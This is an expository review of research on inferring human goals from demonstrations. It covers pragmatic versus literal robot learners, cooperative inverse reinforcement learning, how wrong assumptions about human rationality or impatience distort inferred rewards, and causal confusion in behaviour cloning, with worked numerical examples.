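Teaching raises even the literal learner's score by 0.137, although that learner does not assume anyone is teaching. The learner's assumption matters much less. Wrongly assuming that the person is teaching lowers the score by 0.037, and wrongly assuming that the person is just doing the task lowers it by 0.027. The pragmatic learner reasons that a person with a particular goal would probably have taken the distinctive route to it, so it becomes overconfident when the person wasn't trying to be clear.

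Both learners still consider Y more likely after the shared route. If only their best guess counted, both would be right 75 per cent of the time with a doer and 87.5 per cent of the time with a teacher. A robot's mistake about teaching therefore does harm only when it changes what the robot does, or when the robot's confidence matters.

### Which error is worse?

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove a general ranking for tasks in which the person and the robot share the same payoff, U:

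U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(doer, literal) ≥ U(doer, pragmatic)

The proof has three steps. The pragmatic strategy is defined as the best one to use with a teacher, so the literal strategy can't beat it there. Milli and Dragan assume that with a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as a doer, which gives the middle inequality. The literal strategy is defined as the best one to use with a doer, so the pragmatic strategy can't beat it there. The proof doesn't require people to be rational, only that their attempts to teach don't leave a literal robot worse off.

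Milli and Dragan conclude that a literal robot may be the safer choice. The ranking alone does not establish this, because the two mismatched pairs contain different people and a designer chooses only the robot. The literal robot is paired with a teacher, whose demonstrations are clearer than those the pragmatic robot gets from a doer. In the example with two routes, every inequality holds, yet the pragmatic robot has the higher average score if more than about 57 per cent of people teach. The designer needs to know how common teaching is and how serious each error is, and the theorem provides neither.

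### When real people try to teach

Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on human demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected on the coloured grid. The robots initially treated the eight possible reward functions as equally likely, and guessed the most probable one after each demonstration. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with people who were doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were showing it. But when people were showing the task, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, whereas the theorem predicts it would do better. This difference was not statistically reliable.

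When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better. The problem was therefore that real teachers differed from the model. Some people in the showing group may not really have been teaching. The teaching model described 70 per cent of that group better than the doing model did, while the doing model described 90 per cent of the doing group better.

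In a simulation with 70 per cent teachers and 30 per cent doers, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. In another simulation, each person switched between teaching and doing from one action to the next. The pragmatic robot was 97 per cent accurate when everyone taught in about half of their actions, but 90 per cent accurate when each simulated person taught at the rate estimated for a real participant. Differences between people seem to have reduced accuracy more than inconsistent teaching by everyone did.

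Milli and Dragan acknowledge that this explains only part of the result. Even at 90 per cent, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so the real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too, perhaps including ordinary mistakes unrelated to teaching. Milli and Dragan think the best reason to prefer the literal robot is that it tolerates such unidentified departures.

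An obvious remedy is to give the pragmatic robot a better model of people. A mixture of the teaching and doing models predicted the showing group's actions far better than either model alone, but a robot using the mixture inferred the colours no more accurately. Milli and Dragan explain that predicting actions and inferring goals are different tasks, and give an example that we can restate with two goals and three routes:

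| True goal | Demonstrations by left, middle and right route | Model A's probabilities | Model B's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 1, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Second | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 |

Model A matches the frequencies exactly and makes the nine demonstrations four times as probable as model B does. Only the middle route leaves any doubt about the goal. With equal priors, A then gives each goal 1/2, while B gives the second goal 2/3, and the second goal is the true one in two of the three cases. Multiplied over all nine demonstrations, the probability given to the true goals is 1/8 for A and 4/27 for B, so the worse predictor infers better. (The paper prints B's figure as 8/81, which would reverse the result, but its own table of probabilities gives 4/27.)

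The example works because the priors are wrong. The second goal occurs twice as often as the first, and B's error happens to compensate for that. With the correct priors of 1/3 and 2/3, A would do better at both tasks. But the broader point doesn't depend on this coincidence. A model could be badly wrong about how often people hesitate, whatever their goal, and still infer their goals well, because habits unrelated to the goal cancel out of Bayes' rule.

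The theorem is general as long as its assumptions hold, but the experimental result is much narrower. The experiment used one small grid, one model of teaching with settings taken from an earlier study, and people who expected another person, not a robot, to watch them. Although it is weak evidence that a pragmatic robot will usually do badly with people who are trying to teach, it is good evidence that this can happen.

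### A reward that only the person knows

In the grid test, the robot only had to interpret a finished demonstration. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats learning as part of a longer collaboration. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. A robot that adopted the goals it inferred might learn from its owner's morning routine to want coffee for itself. In the cooperative game, the robot is rewarded when the owner gets coffee. The person therefore has a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, although neither is rewarded separately for doing so.

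The office-supplies example shows why ordinary expert behaviour may teach a robot poorly. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A literal robot concludes that θ is above 1/2 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1 in total, the robot concludes that the person values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on their own items but gains 3.2 from the robot's.

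The gain requires only that the person understand how a literal robot, one that does not expect teaching, will react. But the best joint strategies in the game assume more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define them as the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the person learned the reward, and people rarely coordinate with a new robot in advance.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaces the perfectly rational person with someone who follows the noisy choice rule. The value of each action now includes its effect on the robot's belief, and hence on what the robot will do next. The robot interprets actions using the same rule, and in the solution the person's choices and the robot's interpretations are consistent with each other. The person teaches only to the extent that a better-informed robot helps finish the task.

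In one simulated kitchen, a person wants soup, but the robot initially expects salad, which needs spinach. On her second turn, the person waits. A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fails to infer that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, and helps to make soup.

With four recipes and a rationality coefficient of 5, teachers and pragmatic robots cooked the right meal 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for doers and literal robots. With a coefficient of 1, when people often choose badly, the figures were only 29 and 24 per cent. Both comparisons change the person and the robot together, so they can't separate the effect of teaching from the effect of expecting it. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,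 simulated the mismatched pairs in a similar kitchen. These are their success rates for robots that expected no mistakes:

| Simulated person | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching, no mistakes | 100% | 100% |
| Teaching, some mistakes | 96% | 97% |
| Doing, no mistakes | 74% | 70% |
| Doing, some mistakes | 36% | 38% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the person. With a flawless doer, the pragmatic robot succeeded 74 per cent of the time and the literal one 70 per cent, but the gap is probably chance, because in theory the pragmatic robot can't do better in that case. With teachers, a literal robot did do worse if it expected people to make mistakes, succeeding only about 75 per cent of the time.

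Waiting is also a signal in this kitchen, but it means something different. When the choice is between a sandwich and tomato soup, waiting signals that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would prepare tomatoes. The person and robot must therefore agree on what else the person could usefully have done. Fisac and colleagues point out that a task can have several workable conventions. A blue button could mean "fetch the red object" if both partners expected it to. People tend to choose the obvious convention, but the equations don't guarantee that a robot will choose the same one.

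### Teachers and learners trained in simulation

A robot might also become easier to understand, or better at understanding, through training. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained simulated robot arms to arrange three blocks in 35 ways. Some teachers received an extra reward whenever they could infer their own goal from their movements. When the red and green blocks started together and the blue one apart, an ordinary teacher moved blue next to red whether its goal was to put those two together or to bring all three together. A teacher with the extra reward gave a different demonstration for each goal. Across 500 situations chosen to be ambiguous, 9 per cent of that teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous, compared with 64 per cent of the ordinary teacher's.

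The learner inferred the goal of a demonstration as in Bayesian IRL, but it used its own policy (its way of choosing actions) as the model of the demonstrator. In effect, it looked for the goal that would have made it act the same way. The teacher then confirmed or rejected its guess. Learners that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call pragmatic received an extra reward when their movements revealed their own goals. The next table gives the percentage of goals that each learner inferred and reached, averaged over five training runs.

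| Teacher and learner | Inferred, 100 demonstrations per goal | Reached, 100 per goal | Inferred, 1,000 per goal | Reached, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, literal | 30.9 | 50.2 | 75.3 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, pragmatic | 61.3 | 84.8 | 76.0 | 96.6 |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6 | 62.7 | 80.0 | 94.5 |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2 | 89.4 | 84.7 | 97.1 |

Both kinds of extra reward helped, especially when demonstrations were scarce. The pragmatic learner did well even with an ordinary teacher, although Milli and Dragan rank that combination last. The two results are consistent because this learner doesn't assume that anyone is teaching. It learns to behave more distinctively for each goal, which helps it use its own policy to infer other robots' goals. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither robot has a model of the other.

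A robot can most easily use itself as a model of its partner when the two have the same body and similar training, as these robots did. The method was also fragile. When the researchers added behaviour cloning of the demonstrations to a learner's training, it still reached 53 per cent of the goals but correctly inferred only 2 per cent, about the same as guessing among 35 goals. Cloning had changed the action probabilities that the inference relied on.

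### Getting past what a literal robot can learn

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) makes the strongest recent case for pragmatic robots. (A corrigible robot is one that a person can redirect.) The paper describes a person and a robot taking turns to build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will place the third and the robot the fourth. The shape can be tall, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or wide, which needs both at the side.

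A person who wants the tall shape and ignores the robot can start with either placement, but one who wants the wide shape has to start at the side. The side placement is thus like the shared route to X and Y. Let b be the robot's initial probability for the wide shape. If the person makes no mistakes, a literal robot that sees a side placement raises this probability to

b ÷ [b + (1 − b)/2] = 2b/(1 + b)

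If b is 0.2, the result is 1/3. The robot still expects the tall shape and puts its block on top. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side. Both sequences produce the tall shape, so a person who wants the wide one can't get it. The robot can't solve the problem by assuming the person is more rational, because placing a block at the side is correct for both goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling.

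The pragmatic robot considers how a teacher would act towards a literal robot that sometimes slips. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. With b at 0.2 and a rationality coefficient of 1 for the literal robot, a person who wants the tall shape can expect about 1.76 points after placing a block on top and 1.32 after placing it at the side. The top placement is better because it makes the literal robot certain of the shape, so a slip is less likely. For the wide shape, the expected score is 0.68 points after a side placement and −0.24 after a top one. A perfectly rational teacher therefore places the block on top for the tall shape and at the side for the wide one. When the pragmatic robot sees a side placement, it becomes certain of the wide shape, however unlikely it thought that shape before.

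The slips are essential because without them the literal robot would complete the tall shape after either placement, and the teacher would have no reason to prefer the top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best joint strategy if each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling.

The person must also be extremely consistent. With a rationality coefficient of 1, a side placement raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape from 0.20 to only about 0.31, slightly below the literal ceiling. The belief reaches 0.53 with a coefficient of 3 and about 0.95 with a coefficient of 10. The person must know or work out the robot's current belief as well. The analysis leaves out odd moves, such as putting a block far away, and the tests were computations without human participants.

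Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that pragmatic robots give people more control, even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. Their example can also show a drawback of that control. Suppose 20 per cent of people want the wide shape, and the robot knows this. A literal robot builds the right shape 80 per cent of the time with both teachers and doers. A fully pragmatic robot always builds the right shape with teachers, but does so only 60 per cent of the time with doers, because it treats every side placement as a request for the wide shape.

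| Share who want the wide shape | Cost of wrongly assuming teaching | Cost of wrongly assuming doing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| 20% | 20 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| 30% | 5 percentage points | 30 percentage points |

Neither assumption about whether a person is teaching is always safer. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lets teachers ask for an unlikely shape, but someone who doesn't know how the robot interprets demonstrations may ask for that shape by accident.

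### Tests with live users

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study in which twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, cooked with a virtual robot of each kind. Each person worked with each robot four times, once each with two, three, four and five possible recipes. The pragmatic robot was reliably better only with five recipes, and ten people preferred it overall. The researchers told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected teaching and the other was only an "observer". Many said they had behaved similarly with both, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as fast as possible. If most people taught both robots this way, the pilot mainly compares how the robots respond to teachers. Unlike the grid test, the pilot favours the pragmatic robot, but its sample is tiny and the participants knew what each robot expected.

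Other researchers have tried to make teaching clearer so that the robot has less to guess. In the user study in *CIVIL* (2025), people placed markers and named relevant objects while guiding a robot. The trained robot failed to pick up a cup in 15 per cent of tests, compared with 48 per cent when it was trained by behaviour cloning. The study seems to have had only ten users, judging by the reported statistics. The robot also had both extra information and a different learning method, so the result supports richer lessons rather than pragmatic inference.

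*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study in which users were told to demonstrate only what the robot didn't understand about moving a mug. In one condition the robot just requested a demonstration, in another it first showed how it would move, and in a third it explained which part of the task it hadn't understood. Such instructions make it more reasonable for the robot to assume that the person is teaching, and from the robot's explanation, the person knows which lesson to give. A robot can also draw out the information through its own actions, as in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), where it takes turns with a person to cook one of 30 possible recipes.

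People may also change how they teach as they get to know a robot. *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) examines this in a four-phase user study in which people teach a simulated arm with guidance from the robot, then without it, and finally on a new task. If guidance changes which demonstrations people choose, a robot that estimates only once whether its owner is teaching will misread later lessons.

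## Inferring rewards from a demonstrator who makes mistakes

A robot can correctly assume that a person is only doing a task and still infer the wrong goal, because people often fail to choose what they prefer. Some errors are random, as when someone who prefers tea picks up coffee without looking. Others come from a bias that pushes choices the same way each time, as when someone who wants to eat well keeps giving in to doughnuts. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) usually allows only for random error, using the noisy choice rule, in which a higher β means fewer mistakes.

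### When the learner gets β wrong

Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 80 per cent of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Under the noisy choice rule,

β × (reward of tea − reward of coffee) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The choices reveal only this product. A learner who assumes β is 1 concludes that tea is worth 1.39 points more than coffee, and one who assumes β is 5 concludes that it is worth 0.28 more. Both learners know that the person prefers tea. They also make the same predictions about the person's next choice between the two drinks, so watching more of these choices would not show either learner that its β is wrong.

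The strength of a preference matters when the learner weighs it against something else. If making tea takes the robot an extra point of effort, the first learner makes tea and the second makes coffee. An error in β does less harm if the learner infers all the rewards from choices made with the same care, because the error then scales them all by the same factor.

A learner that ignores changes in β can misjudge rewards when it combines evidence from different situations. Suppose a person in a hurry, whose β is 1, picks a quiet street over an ordinary one 80 per cent of the time. On a relaxed day, when β is 5, the same person picks a short street over an ordinary one just as often. Quietness is then worth 1.39 points and shortness 0.28. A learner that uses the same β for both days would conclude that quietness and shortness are worth the same. But on a relaxed day, the odds of the person choosing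 a quiet street over a short one would be 256 to 1.

An error in β also changes how quickly a learner becomes confident. Suppose the learner starts out thinking that tea and coffee are equally likely to be the better drink by 1 point, then sees the tea drinker take coffee by mistake. Its belief that coffee is better rises to 73 per cent if it assumes β is 1, and to 99 per cent if it assumes β is 5. A learner that overestimates β therefore treats a single slip as strong evidence, while one that underestimates β mostly just needs more demonstrations.

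Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a test that supports the same conclusion. Their method estimates a range of plausible values for each action and infers the rewards from them. They simulated demonstrators on grids with four values of β, from random to optimal, and for each demonstrator they trained four learners, each assuming a different one of those values. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations. When there were few demonstrations, the learner did best by assuming a less reliable demonstrator than the real one. Overall, slightly underestimating β seemed to do less harm than overestimating it.

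The test measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action, so it gives little information about how strong the preferences are. A learner whose β was five times too high and whose rewards were five times too small would get a perfect score. In their main experiments, Bajgar and colleagues gave the learner the same β that had generated the demonstrations, which nobody could do with a human demonstrator. They suggest that future methods estimate β along with the rewards. But choices depend only on the product of β and the rewards, so the estimate would depend on the learner's prior assumptions about the size of the rewards.

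More demonstrations may not correct the errors caused by a wrong assumption about the expert. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses the conditions for each demonstration, such as the weight or friction of an object. If the learner knows β, its loss from acting on the inferred reward after n rounds is roughly proportional to 1/n. If the assumed β is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but with an additional error proportional to the expert's shortfall from optimal behaviour. Small mistakes about the expert therefore do limited damage, but the additional error depends on the expert, so further rounds would presumably not remove it.

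### A separate β for each feature

People can also be careful about one part of a task and careless about another. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, in which a robot requests extra demonstrations of moving a mug, gives the example of someone carrying coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances. *Robots That Know What to Ask* models this with a separate β for each feature of the task:

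p(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Here φ measures a feature along the path, such as distance from the laptop, θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how consistently they attend to it. If θ is 2 and β is 0.1, their product is 0.2, the same as for someone who pays full attention (β = 1) but hardly cares (θ = 0.2). The demonstrations look the same in both cases, and a learner with a single β for all features will infer that the person hardly cares.

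The robot therefore looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person were attending to them. It judges this from simulations of demonstrators who do or don't pursue each feature. Asking the person about such a feature should raise their β for it in the next demonstration. Features that don't matter to anyone also vary widely, so the method uses a language model to judge which ones are worth asking about.

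### A doughnut now or dinner later

A bias can do more harm than random error because it can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose someone can have a doughnut now, worth 6 points to them, or wait an hour for a dinner worth 10. Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of impatience, divides a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets how impatient the person is. If k is 1 and d is in hours, the dinner counts for only 5 points when they choose. With β at 1, they take the doughnut 73 per cent of the time.

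A learner who assumes the demonstrator is patient concludes that the doughnut is worth 1 point more than the dinner, when it is worth 4 points less. Seeing the same choice repeatedly makes this learner more confident in the wrong conclusion. A learner who allows for the demonstrator's present bias and knows k correctly concludes that the doughnut is worth 1 point more than half the dinner. This doesn't determine the two values, because it would also be true if each were worth 2 points.

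To find out more, the second learner needs to see the person choose further ahead. Suppose the person commits to one of the options three hours before the doughnut and four hours before the dinner. The doughnut then counts for 6/4 = 1.5 points and the dinner for 10/5 = 2, so the person chooses dinner 62 per cent of the time. The table shows what each learner concludes from many choices. The last column combines equal numbers of early and late choices.

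| Learner's assumption | Immediate choices only | Immediate and advance choices |
|---|---|---|
| The person is patient | Doughnut better by 1 | Doughnut better by 0.22 |
| The person has present bias, with k = 1 | Doughnut worth 1 more than half the dinner | Dinner better by 4 |

The patient model can't explain why the person's preference changes with the delay, so the learner treats the change as noise and still gets the order wrong.

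*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a learner that doesn't know k in advance. It estimates a person's preferences, beliefs, impatience and randomness together. In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. She doesn't foresee that the doughnuts will become more tempting as she gets closer. Beth has similar preferences but foresees this, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

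From Alice's path, the model infers either that her choices are very erratic or that she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not enough to resist them. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have taken her detour to get there, not knowing it was closed. A false belief can therefore produce the same path as an effort to avoid temptation.

In another example, someone goes to the doughnut shop on two trips out of three and to the café on the other. The model with present bias gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, while a model without it infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. That probability is not far above even, and it depends partly on the prior, rising if the prior makes very erratic choices less likely.

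Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of paths like Alice's and Beth's. Participants gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's path and avoiding it for Beth's, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety. They had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café, so the experiment shows that people readily attribute a lapse to temptation, but it is weaker evidence that they would discover the preference from the lapse itself.

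### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

The contrast between the tea drinker and the doughnut eater also holds in longer tasks. Rearranging the equation for Q, the value of an action in the grid tasks, gives the reward for the action itself, with γ as the discount factor:

R = Q − γ × (highest Q in the next situation)

If the learner's β is twice the true value, it infers differences in Q that are half their true size, and the equation then makes the differences in reward half as large too. The best course of action stays the same. (Choices also leave a constant undetermined in each situation, but this doesn't affect which actions are best in that environment.)

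With a wrong γ, the learner's reward for each action is off by

(true γ − assumed γ) × (highest Q in the next situation)

This error varies from one action to another. A learner who assumes too much patience underestimates the reward for actions that lead to something good later. For the hour before dinner, the person's γ is effectively 1/2. A learner who knows that dinner is worth 10 but assumes a γ of 1 would have to conclude that waiting for it is unpleasant, with a reward of −5. It might then bring the person a doughnut to spare them the wait.

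### The same behaviour from opposite wants

These examples assume that the learner knows roughly what kind of mistakes to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without that knowledge. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's wants into behaviour, including skill, habits and biases. The learner has to infer both the reward and the planner. Suppose someone always takes the doughnut when offered a doughnut or a salad.

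| What the person wants | Planner | What a helpful robot would bring |
|---|---|---|
| The doughnut | Picks the best option | The doughnut |
| The salad | Gives in to temptation | The salad |
| The salad | Picks the worst option | The salad |
| Neither in particular | Takes the doughnut regardless | Either |

Every row fits the person's behaviour perfectly. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour regardless of the reward, so watching the person rules out no rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann add, drawing on an earlier theorem, that whatever the robot does, some reward will make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

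The noisy choice rule allows for the planner that picks the worst option. If β and the rewards all change sign, their product stays the same, and so do the predicted choices. Researchers rule this out by requiring β to be positive, which is an assumption about people that few would dispute but that the choices don't support.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. Any such program contains everything needed to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. A planner that ignores the reward comes close to this limit, because it needs only the program for the behaviour and a few extra instructions. The explanation that the person wants to do exactly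 what they do at every moment also comes close, even though it implies that a smoker who wishes to quit wants every cigarette they smoke.

A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program because it has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that much of this information isn't in the behaviour, since people disagree about what counts as irrational, and even one person's judgement can change. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic explanation was the shortest.

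The problem of opposite wants doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a couple of minus signs, so the program's length hardly changes. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so even a small difference in length could favour one version. But the favoured version would depend on how briefly the programming language expresses "best" and "worst", which isn't evidence of what the person wants.

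### Can anything separate wants from biases?

Armstrong and Mindermann propose addressing this problem by adding assumptions about what people want and what mistakes they make. They point out that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. People can't infer this from behaviour alone, so they must already share some assumptions. Evans and colleagues' learner makes progress because it also starts with an assumption, that the demonstrator makes only a few kinds of mistake.

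Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead and that the number varies with the situation. Citing Armstrong and Mindermann, and later work by Skalse and Abate, they note that different combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour. Their model correctly predicted 65 per cent of actions in a road-crossing game played by 52 people, compared with 55 per cent for a standard IRL method, and 72 per cent compared with 63 per cent in a driving game with 47 players. But it inferred rewards consistent with those from the standard method, so the better predictions seem to come mainly from a better model of planning. As with the tea drinker, accurate predictions don't show that the inferred rewards are right.

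Economists who infer preferences from choices have the same problem, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In one study they describe, researchers inferred what Danish car owners want in order to estimate the effects of lower taxes on new cars and higher taxes on fuel. If the owners' choices reflect a bias, a model could predict their purchases well and still be wrong about whether the tax change would leave people better off. Separating biases from preferences matters less in some applications. To suggest a good route, for example, it may be enough to know which routes travellers tend to choose. Rawat and Rust also describe an IRL system, trained on 110 million Google Maps trips, that improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

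Changing the environment can settle some questions about what a person wants. If the only way to the coffee machine passes a window with a view, an observer can't tell whether someone who walks there likes the view. Adding a second route without a window would help. According to Villin and colleagues, earlier work showed that as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve this ambiguity. Their learner, which picks the most informative conditions, needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

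But these results assume that the learner correctly models how the person chooses. Someone who always picks the option they like best would behave identically, in every environment, to someone with opposite preferences who always picks the option they like least. Seeing the doughnut eater choose at two different delays helped only because the learner already knew how delay affected the eater's choices.

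The learner could also ask, as the robot that is unsure about the laptop does when it requests a demonstration that takes the laptop into account. But an answer is also behaviour, and a planner that ignores the reward could have produced it. So the learner has to assume that people usually mean what they say and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. Even so, assuming that people are usually sincere when asked is much safer than assuming that they never give in to temptation.

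### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can also assume a limit on how badly a demonstrator does, without assuming why. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), each demonstrator has a limit, ε, on how far their average reward can fall short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators are within their limits. Kim and colleagues call these functions the feasible reward set.

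Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that rewards are scaled to add up to 1 for the person who chooses tea 80 per cent of the time. If tea is better by g, the person loses g on the 20 per cent of occasions when they choose coffee. Their average loss is 0.2g, which can be at most 0.1, so g can be at most 0.5. If coffee is better by g, they lose g on the 80 per cent of occasions when they choose tea, so 0.8g can be at most 0.1 and g at most 0.125. The feasible set therefore runs from coffee being better by 0.125 to tea being better by 0.5.

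Suppose a second person with the same tastes chooses tea 95 per cent of the time and has a limit of 0.02. Coffee can then be better than tea by at most 0.02, and tea better than coffee by at most 0.4. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but cannot enlarge it.

The same method keeps the learner from drawing a false conclusion about the doughnut eater. When the two rewards are scaled to add up to 1, the doughnut is worth 0.375 and the dinner 0.625, a difference of 0.25. The person takes the doughnut 73 per cent of the time, so they fall short of the best choice by about 0.18 on average. If ε is 0.2, the set runs from the doughnut being better by 0.74 to the dinner being better by 0.27. This includes the true difference but doesn't determine which the person prefers. If ε were 0.1, the dinner could be better by at most 0.14, and the set would exclude the true difference.

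Kim and colleagues prove that imperfect demonstrators can be enough to recover the right set of rewards, even if none of them is close to optimal. The demonstrators must behave differently enough that every seriously wrong reward would put at least one of them over their limit. The limits must also be close to the demonstrators' real shortfalls, because a limit set too low can exclude the true reward, and one set too high excludes few wrong ones. Kim and colleagues construct cases in which their method approaches the right set, while a standard IRL method with a separate β for each demonstrator keeps making an error of a fixed size. Those cases assume that the limits are correct, which gives their method an advantage it might not have in practice.

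The set also always includes a reward function that makes every action equally good, since nobody could fall short under it. This corresponds to the person in the earlier table who has no preference between the doughnut and the salad. Kim and colleagues therefore add ways of choosing among the rewards in the set, and report that experiments on grids and on fine-tuning a language model agreed with their theory. Someone still has to supply the limits on how far the demonstrator falls short. A factory could estimate this for a robot operator from the number of parts they drop, but nobody can measure how far a doughnut falls short of what a person wants without already knowing what the person wants.

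## A driving policy that copies the wrong cue

Behaviour cloning avoids having to work out what a person wants, because the machine only predicts the demonstrator's next action and copies it. But a machine can predict well from the wrong cue and then act badly once it is in control.

### What the training measures

For behaviour cloning, a demonstration is a list of pairs. Each pair contains an observation x, such as a camera image, and the action a that the demonstrator took at that moment. The machine's policy, π, gives each action a probability for each observation. Training adjusts the policy to make the following loss as small as possible:

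loss = average over all pairs of −ln π(a|x)

If the demonstrator braked in 80 per cent of the moments that looked a certain way, the loss is lowest when the policy gives braking a probability of 0.8 in those moments. The loss has no term for why the demonstrator braked or for what braking does to the car.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the danger with two imaginary driving policies. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

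An invented example shows why training doesn't catch the mistake. Suppose a recording of 1,000 moments includes ten stops, and the driver brakes for ten moments at each. The light shows whether the driver was braking one moment earlier. A policy that copies the light is wrong for one moment at the start of each stop, before the light comes on, and for one moment just after the stop, before the light goes off. With those 20 mistakes, it is still right 98 per cent of the time. A policy that responds to pedestrians but gets 30 moments wrong is right only 97 per cent of the time.

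On the road, the light is off at first, so the policy that copies it doesn't brake, and the light never comes on. Testing the policy on other recordings of the same driver wouldn't expose the problem, because the driver's braking controls the light in those too. The recordings show how often the driver brakes when the light is on, but a good policy depends on whether the driver would brake if someone else switched the light on.

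### The 2019 experiments and remedy

De Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control problems and three Atari games, all standard tasks. They gave one policy the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. They trained an identical network on the same demonstrations without that input. Both policies predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, but the one with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other or never matched it. In Pong, the policy with the extra input played worse even though it predicted the demonstrator's actions more accurately.

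The researchers had planted that cue. They also cite a more natural case, an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error than one that didn't (0.83 against 0.99), but it drove only about half as far and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation, since the policy did better on recordings it hadn't trained on. The comparison doesn't show which part of the history caused the worse driving.

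The proposed remedy treats each subset of the observed features as a hypothesis about what the demonstrator was responding to. A single network learns a policy for each subset by training with a random selection of features hidden each time. The learner then searches for the best subset, either by trying out policies and recording their scores or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree most. Because n features have 2ⁿ subsets, the 30 features in Pong give over a billion, so the method estimates how much each feature helps instead of testing every combination.

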